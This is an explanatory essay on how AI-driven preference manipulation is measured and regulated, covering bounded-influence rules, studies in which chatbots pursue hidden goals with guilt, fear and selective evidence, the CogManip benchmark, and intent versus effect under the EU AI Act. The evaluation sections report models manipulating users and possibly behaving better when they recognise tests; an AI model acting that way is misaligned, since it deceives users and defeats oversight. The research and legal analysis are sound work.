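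Some participants seemed to consider fewer features as the study went on, while others seemed to vary at random. Keswani and colleagues say that AI systems should follow a change that comes from reflection and ignore one that comes from tiredness or wandering attention. But the answers alone rarely show why a participant changed. A woman who stops considering patients' past drinking may have decided that holding it against them is unfair, or she may be trying to finish the survey faster.

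This also matters when measuring a system's effect on people. Suppose an auditor asks 100 users of an app the same question a month apart, and 15 give a different answer. A similar number might have changed their answers without the app, although opinions about kidneys may be more or less stable than tastes in video. A comparison group would show whether the app increased the number of changed answers, but not which of the 15 people had thought about their answers.

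### Limiting the size of the change

Kanwal and Tran propose a rule of bounded influence that avoids asking why a person changed. They compare the preferences someone would have under the system's policy, *π*, with those she would have under a baseline policy, *π*₀. The gap at time *t* is

*Δ*(*t*) = *d*(average *θ*(*t*) under *π*, average *θ*(*t*) under *π*₀),

where *θ*(*t*) now stands for the person's preferences and *d* is some measure of distance. The rule sets two limits:

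*Δ*(0) + *Δ*(1) + … + *Δ*(*T*) ≤ *B*, and *Δ*(*t*) ≤ *δ* at every time *t*.

*B* is a budget for the whole period, and *δ* is the limit for each step. Suppose Ana's original taste is 0, her changed taste is 1, and her taste would stay at 0 under the baseline. If the app shows her outrage from the start, the gap is 1 from day six to day 20, which adds up to 15. If it shows her cooking for five days first, her taste changes five days later and the total is 10. A budget of 12 allows only the delayed version, although Ana ends up with the same taste in both. Counting enough extra days would rule out the delayed version too, but with any fixed period, a change near the end adds little to the total.

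Kanwal and Tran's limit for each step caps the size of the gap at each moment, although they describe it as a limit on how fast preferences change. If *δ* is 0.3, the rule allows a sudden jump of 0.3, but a slow drift of 0.05 a day breaks it on the seventh day. To limit speed, the rule would have to compare each day's gap with the previous day's.

Using averages creates another loophole. Suppose a feed is equally likely to push an undecided voter far to the left or equally far to the right. If her position is recorded as a single number, its average stays in the centre and the gap is zero, even though she is certain to end up at one extreme.

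These details could be fixed, but a deeper problem is that the size of a change is a poor guide to whether it is good. Losing the desire to smoke may be a large change for the better, while coming to like gambling slightly more may be a small change for the worse. Kanwal and Tran partly address this through their choice of baseline. In some settings the baseline could be minimal intervention, but for an educational system they suggest a human tutor. The maths software would then pass if it changed its pupil about as much as a good teacher would. They also warn that no intervention is an inadequate baseline when a person's existing path involves addiction, violence or discrimination, since protecting her agency might require changing that path.

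### Which standards need a view of what is good?

If the app had shown Ana opera instead of outrage, with all the numbers unchanged, some people would say that it had educated her. In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues likewise note that the mathematics in their own examples can describe influence that seems desirable if the story is changed. Under a standard based only on the numbers, either both cases would count as manipulation or neither would.

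Counting every significant change as manipulation, or setting one limit for all changes, requires no view of what is good for Ana. Setting a higher limit for opera, or using a music teacher as the baseline, does require one. The natural-shift standard depends on a factual question about what would have happened, but also on the judgement that Ana is better off staying near that path, which would be wrong for many people with an addiction. Farquhar and colleagues' method avoids ranking her possible tastes, but somebody must first decide which parts of her the system may not use.

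Choosing between Ana's earlier and later preferences means judging which should have authority. Someone could in principle do this without any opinion about opera, but people who trust her earlier preferences when the app shows her outrage, and her later ones when it shows her opera, have probably already decided which taste is better for her.

Meta-preferences come closest to a solution, because they rely on Ana's own view of what is good. She may have wanted to appreciate opera but not to enjoy being angry. If those wishes were clear before she used the app, an auditor can use them to distinguish the two changes without imposing anyone else's values. The auditor needs another standard if she had no clear wish or if the app gave her one.

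Judging how a preference changed requires a view about good ways to change one's mind, but not about which tastes are worth having. This standard implies that Ana could legitimately come to love outrage videos if she sought them out, understood what they were doing to her and could easily have stopped.

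## What do tests of language models measure when they measure manipulation?

Researchers who test language models for manipulation usually give the model a goal and hide it from the person the model talks to. They then count the manipulative tactics the model uses, or measure how much the person's beliefs or choices change. The results are good evidence of how well a model can steer people when asked to, but weaker evidence of whether it would develop such an aim by itself or whether people's preferences change after talking to it.

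### A chatbot against a set of cards

In March 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind published a large test of this kind on the company's own model, Gemini 3 Pro. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people. The researchers ran separate experiments on public policy, investment and health in each of three countries, the UK, the US and India.

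One approach to testing defines manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion that deliberately gets around a person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. On this definition, even a failed attempt does some wrong, so the tests measure the model's tactics separately from its effect on people.

Participants first gave their opinion. In the investment experiments, for example, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. About a third of participants then read a set of cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to Gemini for at least five exchanges, not knowing that the researchers had told it which side to argue for. For half of these conversations, the researchers also instructed Gemini to use particular manipulative tactics. For the other half, they instead instructed it not to invent facts or deceive anyone.

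Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and made choices that seemed to have real consequences, such as whether to give part of their bonus to a campaign group. At the end, the researchers told them that the campaign groups, funds and health supplements were made up. The table shows how many people did what the researchers were looking for. The figures for changing sides include only people who started on the opposite side from the cards or the chatbot.

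| Outcome | Cards | Chatbot with a hidden goal | Chatbot with a hidden goal and instructions to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated from their bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Investment: changed preferred fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Investment: invested a bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed preferred supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
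| Health: gave up bonus money for a trial pack | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The chatbot had its largest effect on investment, where it roughly tripled the odds that someone would change their preferred fund. In the health experiments, the version without manipulative instructions did no better than the cards. Participants found the chatbot less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health than on the other subjects. The health cards may also have been harder to beat, because the researchers presented them as reviews from a focus group.

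Behaviour changed less than opinions did. The differences in donations and in paying for a supplement were not statistically significant. The difference in investing the bonus was significant, but people invested it in whichever plan they had chosen, so the difference may reflect confidence in their plan more than agreement with the chatbot.

A test that measured only opinions would also have ranked the countries differently from one that measured behaviour. On policy and health, Indian participants were more likely than the others to commit to an action, although the experiments strengthened their existing opinions less often.

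### Why more tactics didn't mean more success

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish a model's propensity, which is how often it uses manipulative tactics, from its efficacy, which is how successfully it changes people. To measure propensity, they had another language model check Gemini's replies in the policy experiments for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt and fear, false urgency, and maligning other groups. Gemini used at least one of these tactics in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to, and in 8.8% when not. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly on any of the policy outcomes.

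One likely reason is that most replies contained none of the tactics, even when Gemini had instructions to use them. Most of the persuasion in both versions may have come from ordinary arguments, which would fit the earlier finding that political chatbots persuade best when they rely on facts and evidence.

The tactics also seem to differ in how well they work. People were less likely to move towards the chatbot's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, which were among its most common tactics. They were more likely to move when it maligned other groups or raised doubts about their sources of information. A model that uses more of all these tactics could therefore be little more persuasive overall. But these are only correlations, not corrected for the number of comparisons made. Gemini may have used guilt mainly when people were already resisting, in which case guilt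 would look ineffective even if it helped.

Errors in counting the tactics could also hide a relationship. The model that checked for tactics was right on about 95% of clear examples but only 57% of a set of difficult ones.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* found a similar gap between tactics and effects. 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for advice on everyday questions, such as whether to start investing. The chatbot had a hidden incentive and a set of manipulative tactics in four of the study's six versions, and no hidden incentive in the other two. The incentive was harmful in two of the four, for example making the user dependent on the chatbot, and beneficial in the other two. Before and after the conversation, participants rated their belief in a related statement, such as "Overworking can improve life outcomes", from 0 to 100.

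Beliefs moved by an average of about 16 points in either direction, and a harmful incentive roughly doubled the odds that someone would move towards the harmful belief. The researchers scored every conversation with several existing methods for detecting manipulation or deception. Only a general rating of persuasiveness was related to how far people's beliefs moved, and the correlation was weak (0.14). Language models did better when the researchers asked them to predict the person's new belief directly (correlations of 0.38 to 0.46), but their predictions were wrong by an average of about 14 to 17 points.

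A company that monitors its chatbot for guilt trips may have good reason to stop them even if they don't work. But a transcript without guilt trips is poor evidence that the chatbot isn't manipulating anyone. Under the covert-intent definition, a chatbot can manipulate people with only true and relevant facts if it chooses them to serve an aim it conceals, and a program that checks for appeals to fear and guilt would miss this.

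### What would an honest chatbot have done?

Talking to Gemini differs from reading short texts on cards in several ways, and part of the effect may come from being able to ask questions. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that this could explain the investment results, because people may have understood the funds better after discussing them. They call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because a change of mind may be due to good arguments, manipulative tactics or both.

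Comparing the two versions of Gemini more cleanly isolates the effect of the instructions to manipulate. The instructions made little difference to the share of people who changed sides on policy or investment, but raised it from 41% to 55% on health. That is probably the study's best evidence that manipulative tactics can add to the effect of a hidden goal, though the version without the instructions may have been an unusually weak baseline.

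In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to talk with one of three AI agents about either financial decisions, such as purchases, or emotional ones, such as how to handle a conflict. One agent tried to benefit the user. Another had a hidden objective and tried to influence the user covertly, which is roughly how the study defines manipulation. The third had a hidden objective and a set of established psychological tactics. Both agents with hidden objectives swayed people's decisions and their ratings of the options, but the one with the tactics was not clearly more effective.

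This rules out the explanation that people changed their minds only because they had talked to an AI. But the helpful agent wasn't arguing for the same options as the other two. An agent that openly argued for a bad purchase might also have persuaded some people to make it. To measure the effect of secrecy, researchers would need a group that hears the same arguments from a chatbot that discloses which option it is promoting. The experiment that labelled a chatbot's tactics during the conversation comes close to this, although its labels also warned people of possible harm.

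None of these designs guarantees that the influence stays hidden, because participants may guess what the chatbot is trying to do. Researchers therefore need to measure covertness as well as design for it. Akbulut and colleagues asked people how far they agreed that the chatbot's main priority was helping them make the best decision. Average agreement was about 3.8 out of 5 on investment, where the chatbot was most effective, and between 2.7 and 3.0 on health, where it was least effective. This pattern would fit with influence working better on people who don't suspect it. But a better conversation could also increase both people's trust in the chatbot and its persuasiveness.

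*The Illusion of Choice* (2026) avoids some of these difficulties by using decisions that have a correct answer. The researchers planted misleading sources among the documents an AI system looks up before replying, and instructed the system to present the evidence selectively. The manipulation reduced the accuracy of people's decisions by up to 50 percentage points. This drop shows that the influence made people worse at deciding, which a change of opinion alone would not show. The method can't be used for tastes, though, because there is no correct answer to whether someone should enjoy bunker videos.

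### Letting a model play the victim

Experiments with people are slow, and ethics limits what researchers can do in them. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases for comparing models. The paper defines manipulation as strategic, covert influence that interferes with or bypasses people's deliberation to move them towards the manipulator's goals. It cites Carroll and colleagues for this definition, but the part about deliberation goes beyond the covert-intent definition.

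The benchmark has 1,000 scenarios, such as a shopper choosing between a new smartwatch and a discounted older one. The model under test receives a performance target, called a "hidden KPI", and a description of the user's weaknesses. In each of four turns, it writes a private plan and then a reply. GPT-4o plays the user. A second copy of GPT-4o reads both the plans and the replies and scores the conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulation strategies.

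Of the 13 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 out of 150 points, significantly more than the other nine. GPT-5.4 is about as capable as those four but was among the lower scorers, which suggests that more capable models are not necessarily more manipulative.

These comparisons are more informative than the scores, because the instructions raise every model's score. They tell the judge that even one extra sympathetic sentence can count as manipulation and that it should not give a zero lightly. They also give the simulated user a 30–60% chance of wavering whenever the model targets a weakness. Yue and colleagues report that users resisted much less when models manipulated more (a correlation of −0.89), but the same judge scored both the manipulation and the resistance, and the user was following a script.

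The judge's scores agreed only moderately with those of human annotators, with a correlation of 0.46 after adjusting for how strict each annotator was. A further experiment suggests one reason, which is that a judge primed to find manipulation may not be able to tell real neutrality from feigned neutrality. When Yue and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its scores for emotional blackmail and for encouraging dependence fell, but its score for feigning neutrality to hide its aims rose. They suggest that the model may simply have worded its replies more cautiously.

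### Whose goal was it?

In all of these studies, the researchers supplied the hidden goal. If Gemini pushes the risky fund because its prompt tells it to, the model may well pass a behavioural test for intent, but the goal came from whoever wrote the prompt. Such results are therefore better evidence about deliberate misuse than about systems that learn to manipulate people by themselves.

The tests can still show how a model pursues a goal. Akbulut and colleagues also had Gemini talk to simulated participants. Its replies contained a manipulative tactic 1.9% of the time when its task was to help them reach a decision, and 22.3% of the time when it had a hidden goal but no instructions about tactics. Simulated participants seem to bring out more of these tactics than real people do, but the comparison suggests that the hidden goal alone was enough to make Gemini use them.

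Yue and colleagues refer to DeepSeek's "spontaneous manipulation tendency". "Spontaneous" seems wrong, because even in the ordinary version of their test they give the model a secret target and a list of the user's weaknesses, and ask how it plans to reach the target.

Supplying the goal also makes manipulation easier to recognise. Two annotators read 17 conversations from *The Hidden Puppet Master* and agreed well on how strongly the chatbot pursued its hidden incentive (0.80, where 1 means perfect agreement). They agreed less on how manipulative it was (0.61), and less still on which tactics individual replies used (0.47). The sample is tiny, but the result fits the idea that people can judge whether a system is pursuing a goal once they know what the goal is. Outside an experiment, an auditor would have to work out the goal first.

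Evidence that a chatbot can acquire such an aim through training comes from the study that rewarded one for the approval of simulated users. In the studies with real people, the chatbots' goals came from written instructions. A test could combine training and real people by taking a model rewarded for, say, longer conversations with real users, giving it no instructions to influence anyone, and checking whether it steers people towards staying in the conversation.

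A good result in a manipulation test would be only partly reassuring. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now distinguish tests from real use more often. A model that recognises a test might use fewer guilt trips than it would with customers.

### From a changed answer to a changed preference

The studies with real people measured participants' answers soon after the conversation, and *The Hidden Puppet Master* acknowledges that it did not check whether the new beliefs lasted. The statements it used also concern what is true or beneficial rather than what someone wants. For example, a woman might come to believe that overworking improves people's lives and still want to go home at five.

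Some of the other measures look more like preferences. Sabour and colleagues asked people to rate the options in a decision, and Akbulut and colleagues asked which of two supplements they preferred. One sleep supplement worked within 20 minutes for most users but left some groggy the next morning, while the other was slower and had fewer side effects. Suppose a woman switches to the fast one after talking to the chatbot. It may have convinced her that grogginess is rare, or it may have made her care less about it. Only the second changes what she wants from a supplement, but her answer on the 0–100 scale would be the same either way. Researchers could separate the two by asking how likely she thinks grogginess is and how much she would mind it.

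Tests that involve repeated use come closer to how tastes form. The Google DeepMind study in which people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for five days is a step in this direction, and so is the large political study that contacted people again after a month. A fuller test of preference change would measure people's preferences repeatedly, compare them with those of people who didn't use the system, and continue after use ends.

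Suppose a travel company wants to know whether its chatbot changes what kind of holiday people like. Researchers randomly divide 3,000 people into three equal groups. One group uses a chatbot trained to sell city breaks, another uses an ordinary travel chatbot, and the third uses neither. Every month, participants choose between a voucher for a city break and one for a camping trip, and a few receive the voucher they chose. After six months the researchers switch off the chatbots, and three months later they offer the choice again. The table gives invented figures for the share of each group choosing the city break.

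| Group | At the start | After six months of use | Three months after use ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot trained to sell city breaks | 20% | 41% | 34% |
| Ordinary travel chatbot | 20% | 27% | 26% |
| No chatbot | 20% | 24% | 24% |

The natural shift, measured in the last group, is 4 percentage points. After six months, the ordinary chatbot has added 3 points, and training a chatbot to sell city breaks has added another 14. Eight of those 14 points remain three months after people stopped using it. If the figure had dropped straight back to 26%, the chatbot would probably have been prompting people's choices without changing their taste.

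The monthly choices would show whether people's preferences drifted slowly or jumped after a particular promotion. Offering the choice twice before anyone used a chatbot would show how much people's answers vary without one. The researchers could also record people's meta-preferences by asking at the start how they would feel about coming to prefer city breaks.

Even this test would measure only the chatbot's effect on people's tastes. To find out whether the chatbot aimed to change them, researchers would still have to retrain it on simulated customers whose tastes can't change.

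Ethics also limits which preferences researchers can try to change. Akbulut and colleagues say that causing real harm in an experiment would be indefensible, and giving people a lasting taste for gambling would cause such harm. Researchers can test milder tastes, such as those for holidays, or study existing products. If they study an existing product, they should try to recruit people who haven't started using it, since stopping use may not undo the change, as the experiment on X's feed found.

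## Does the law look for intent or for effect?

The European Union's main rule against manipulative AI, Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, covers both intent and effect. It bans systems that use certain techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of distorting people's behaviour, so a company can break it without meaning to influence anyone. But the ban applies only where there is significant harm, which excludes most of the changes in taste that people worry recommenders cause.

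The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission published guidelines on how it interprets the ban. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) explains that the guidelines are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### The article, phrase by phrase

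The European Commission divides the article into four conditions, and the ban applies only if all of them hold:

- someone puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it;
- the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- the techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have;
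- the distorted behaviour causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The Act doesn't define "purposefully manipulative". The guidelines apply the phrase to techniques that are designed to influence behaviour in a way that undermines people's autonomy, or that "objectively aim" to do so. Such techniques typically exploit a bias, a psychological weakness or a situation that makes people easier to influence. Grammatically, "purposefully" could apply to deceptive techniques too, but under the guidelines, false or misleading information counts as deceptive if it has the effect of deceiving people, whether or not anyone intended to deceive them.

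A distortion must be substantial to count as material. To make an informed decision, a person must understand the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect her behaviour. Few people who use a video feed understand how it affects them. Their ignorance alone isn't a breach, because the technique must also have made them appreciably worse at deciding.

Applying the words "would not have otherwise taken" means comparing people's decisions with those they would have made without the technique, which raises the same difficulties as estimating a natural shift. The guidelines make this easier by requiring regulators to show only that the system is likely to have the effect, or capable of it. Regulators normally consider how the system would affect an average member of the group it targets, but can consider particular individuals if the manipulation is personalised. This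 exception would matter for a chatbot like the one that encouraged harmful behaviour in the most susceptible 2% of its simulated users, since an average user would have received good advice.

Significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Under the guidelines, whether harm is significant depends on how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises don't normally qualify, while an addiction that builds up over months might. A changed preference is not a harm in itself. Ana's video app may well meet the other conditions for the ban. But it got her to watch 55 extra minutes over 20 days, so the ban would hardly apply unless the outrage also made her ill or led her to hurt someone.

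### How "effect" got into the text

The Commission's original 2021 proposal covered only subliminal techniques that a system used "in order to" distort someone's behaviour and that caused, or were likely to cause, physical or psychological harm. Grady (2022), in *EU's AI Act Resurrects Subliminal Messaging Panic*, argued that other laws already protected people and that even this narrow ban would hold back legitimate uses of AI.

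The Council of the EU (2022), which represents the governments of the member states, proposed a broader text in November 2022. In a recital (an explanatory passage before the articles), it referred to systems with "the objective to or the effect of" distorting behaviour and added that the harm need not be intentional. The techniques still had to be subliminal, but the term now included techniques that people notice but cannot resist.

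Parliament adopted its own amendments on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. Its version of the recital also mentions effects, but that change did not start with Parliament. Parliament mainly widened the range of techniques and harms. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series of articles by a think tank, traces the addition of manipulative and deceptive techniques and of financial harm to Parliament's amendments.

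The European Parliament wanted to include people's "known or predicted personality traits" among the weaknesses that AI systems must not exploit. The final Act's separate ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, Article 5(1)(b), covers only those due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. For a company that tailors advertisements to people's personalities, as researchers had ChatGPT do for the weekend in Rome, the relevant ban is therefore Article 5(1)(a). The guidelines give highly persuasive messages based on personal data as an example of a manipulative technique, provided they lead to significant harm.

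The final text also keeps a trace of the original focus on intent. The 2021 recital warned against presuming an intention to distort behaviour when the distortion results from factors outside a company's control. The final version, on the European Commission's *Recital 29* page, contains a similar warning, although the ban no longer depends on such an intention. The guidelines treat the warning as a point about causes. Under them, a company isn't responsible if a user becomes depressed because of events in her life that the company could not have known about.

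### Why nobody has to intend the manipulation

The Act distinguishes between a company's intention to harm people, to distort their behaviour, and to use a particular technique. Under Recital 29, the company need not intend the harm. According to the guidelines, either an intention to distort behaviour or the effect of distorting it is enough to meet that part of the ban.

The European Commission says that the ban also covers systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so", although the word "purposefully" still seems to require that someone intend the technique. A system may learn manipulative techniques from training data that contain many examples of them, and the guidelines cite *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* on this point. It may also learn them from reinforcement learning with human feedback, if they win approval. The guidelines also say that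 the objective of distorting behaviour can belong to the provider (the company that develops the system), to the deployer (the organisation that uses it) or to the system itself, as an implicit objective. An implicit objective of this kind is close to as-if intent. The guidelines don't say how to identify one, but the tests that block or guarantee an outcome are one way.

One of their examples is a wellbeing chatbot that its provider designed to encourage a healthy lifestyle. The chatbot exploits some users' weaknesses and gets them to exercise for too long without rest or water, which could reasonably be expected to give somebody a heart attack. The ban applies if the provider took no appropriate steps to prevent this harm, even though it wanted users to be healthy.

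A system whose manipulation is "merely incidental" does not count as using purposefully manipulative techniques, as long as the provider has taken appropriate measures against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. The guidelines don't explain what makes manipulation incidental. A companion chatbot that learned guilt trips from novels seems to count as using purposefully manipulative techniques, because learning from such data is one of the Commission's examples. If the same chatbot produced a guilt trip once in a million conversations, it would be natural to call that incidental. Many real cases will fall between these two.

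The exception also makes "purposefully" depend partly on the provider's precautions, which isn't what the word normally means. In practice, this makes the ban resemble the law of negligence, in which someone is responsible for harm that a careful person would have foreseen and prevented. Under the guidelines, it matters whether a company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it, such as testing the system, telling users how it works and giving them control over it. Similarly, a chatbot that sometimes produces false statements may fall outside the ban if its provider has warned users and added safeguards, and if the chatbot isn't meant for sensitive settings such as health care or elections.

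### Influence that people notice, and changes in what they value

Recital 29 includes techniques that people are aware of but "not able to control or resist". The ban therefore doesn't require covertness, and is in this respect broader than the covert-intent definition. It could in principle cover a companion app that openly begs its users to stay. But being unable to resist is a high standard, and most users of such an app can still close it. The guidelines give the more extreme example of a companion app whose emotional cues make people so dependent on it that some become suicidal. A companion app that is designed to be appealing but does not lead to unhealthy attachment falls outside the ban.

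The guidelines also allow people to agree to methods they can't perceive. Under them, a language-learning system that uses subliminal techniques is not manipulative if it is open about them and its users freely choose it. A person who asks an app to make her enjoy running could presumably agree to such methods too, if the app told her about them.

The article mentions only behaviour, but the guidelines also cover people's thinking. Their description of subliminal techniques, which is very close to the three-part definition that Franklin, Tomei and Gorman had recommended, includes effects on how people form values and opinions. The guidelines also say that a technique can impair people's decisions by distorting how they form opinions and beliefs. The Future of Privacy Forum finds the reference to values and opinions highly subjective and expects it to be difficult to apply.

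This doesn't achieve the aim of the proposal to add preferences to the Act, because a change in someone's values still has to lead to distorted behaviour and harm. But it could help an investigator act earlier. With the bank's budgeting assistant, a change in students' attitudes to debt would be evidence that harmful loans were reasonably likely, but would not break the law on its own.

### The music platform

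In one of the European Commission's examples, an online music platform infers its users' emotions and recommends songs that suit their moods, while avoiding too many depressing ones. The Commission concludes in its guidelines that this is outside the ban, because people are "just listening to music" and the platform isn't reasonably likely to cause them significant harm.

The example appears in a list of systems that are unlikely to cause significant harm, so the Commission didn't need to decide whether the platform manipulates anyone. The answer might depend on what users know. Elsewhere, the guidelines classify a system as persuasive if it analyses customers' emotions, with their knowledge, to give them better support, and as manipulative if it secretly infers their emotions to offer them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy.

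Suppose the platform instead learns that sad listeners stay longer, and secretly plays them sadder songs late at night. Leo, a listener who used to stop at eleven, now listens until midnight. The technique exploits his mood without his knowledge, and he keeps listening when he would otherwise have gone to bed, so the platform arguably meets every condition of the ban except harm. If he is only a little tired the next day, the ban doesn't apply, even if internal emails show that the company planned this.

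If the platform has thousands of listeners with a history of depression, and some of them become seriously ill after months of this, the ban may well apply. The company could not defend itself by showing that nobody had told the system to make people sad. A stronger defence would be to show that it had tested for such effects and limited how many sad songs anyone heard. The limit is the only safeguard mentioned in the guidelines' original example, and it probably matters a good deal to their conclusion.

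Leo may also come to prefer sad music to the dance music he used to love. His taste would have changed considerably, but the guidelines would give a regulator no reason to object unless the change harmed him.

A system can therefore be both manipulative and legal. Under the guidelines, this is also true of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking, because the health benefits outweigh some temporary discomfort.

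### How other laws treat intent

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which protects consumers from misleading and aggressive business practices, may apply where the harm is too small for the AI Act, because it has no threshold of significant harm. According to the European Commission, an authority only has to prove that a practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision about a transaction, not that it changed anyone's behaviour. A company can break the rules even with accurate information if the way it presents that information distorts the decision. The AI Act takes its idea of material distortion largely from this directive, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that neither law requires the company to have intended the distortion.

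The Digital Services Act bans online platforms from using interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. One of its recitals describes such designs as impairing people's choices "either on purpose or in effect". The ban applies only to online platforms and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, only where the EU's data protection law does not apply. It also covers only interfaces. A hidden "cancel" button is clearly part of an interface, but it is less clear that a recommender's choice of the next video is.

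In financial law, intent can determine whether a trade counts as manipulation. A large purchase of shares tends to raise their price whether or not the buyer wants to mislead anyone, much as a recommender influences its users whatever it shows them. Carroll and colleagues report that US law requires intent for market manipulation and UK law does not, which is broadly right. The US Securities Exchange Act of 1934 prohibits trades that move a share's price if the trader makes them to get others to buy or sell. The UK has two sets of rules. Its financial regulator can fine someone for market manipulation without proving intent, but the crime of creating a misleading impression, under the Financial Services Act 2012, requires that the person intended to create it.

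| Rule | Is intent required? | What else matters |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | No | Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | No | A likely effect on an average consumer's decision |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 25 | No | An online platform's interface that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise impairs their choices |
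| US Securities Exchange Act | Yes | Trading that moves a share's price or creates active trading |
| UK market abuse rules (fines) | No | False or misleading signals, or an artificial price |
| UK Financial Services Act (crime) | Yes | A false or misleading impression of a market, price or value |

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess four kinds of large-scale risk, including harmful manipulation. The code covers what a model would make possible, including when someone else uses it, so signatories have to assess the risk even if they do not intend to manipulate anybody. It refers to distorting people's beliefs as well as their behaviour.

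### A ban without cases

The AI Act's ban has been enforceable since August 2025, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a national authority. In early 2026, about a year after the ban took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any action under Article 5. It described the power to enforce the bans as highly scattered, with some countries dividing the bans among several authorities. Further bans will apply from 2 December 2026, but Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes that the 2025 guidelines don't cover them.

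The lack of cases may mean that companies changed their products to comply, or that the harm threshold excludes nearly everything regulators have looked at. One year is also a short time to investigate a recommender. Without a court ruling, nobody knows whether judges will accept the Commission's view that a system can be purposefully manipulative even if no person intended the manipulation.

### Should the law require intent?

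The main argument for rules based on effects is that intent is hard to prove. Many companies have never planned to change anyone's taste, and if the change results from training, there may be no email or meeting that shows intent. A rule that required human intent would also discourage companies from studying how their apps affect people, because the research would create evidence against them. The technical tests of a system's own intent could supply some of the missing evidence, but outsiders can seldom run them in full.

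Effects are hard to prove too, because people's tastes and opinions also change without any manipulation. Suppose a regulator investigates 1,000 apps, of which 20 are manipulative. Its test for harmful effects flags 90% of the manipulative apps and 5% of the others, so it would catch 18 manipulative apps and accuse 49 innocent ones. Now suppose it also requires evidence of intent, which it finds for 60% of the manipulative apps it has flagged and 10% of the innocent ones. It would then accuse about 5 innocent apps, but catch only about 11 of the 20 manipulative ones.

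An intent requirement also gives companies fair notice. People usually know what they are trying to do, so they can tell in advance whether a rule against it applies to them. It is harder to predict how a recommender will affect millions of people over several years. Fair notice matters more when the penalties are severe. The maximum fine for breaching Article 5 is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the European Commission cites the size of the fines as a reason to interpret the bans narrowly.

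The AI Act addresses these concerns without requiring intent. A company isn't responsible for harm it couldn't reasonably have foreseen, and the guidelines set out which precautions to take. Requiring significant harm should also reduce false accusations, but it protects deliberate manipulators too. If Leo's platform had planned to keep him up by making him sad, it would benefit from this requirement as much as a platform that did so by accident.

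A better rule might let a regulator act on a smaller harm when it has good evidence that a company or its system aimed to change people covertly, and still require it to show significant harm when it doesn't. UK financial law already takes intent into account in much this way, by making it a crime only when someone meant to mislead. The AI Act does something similar only for fines, where Article 99 requires authorities to consider whether the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently.
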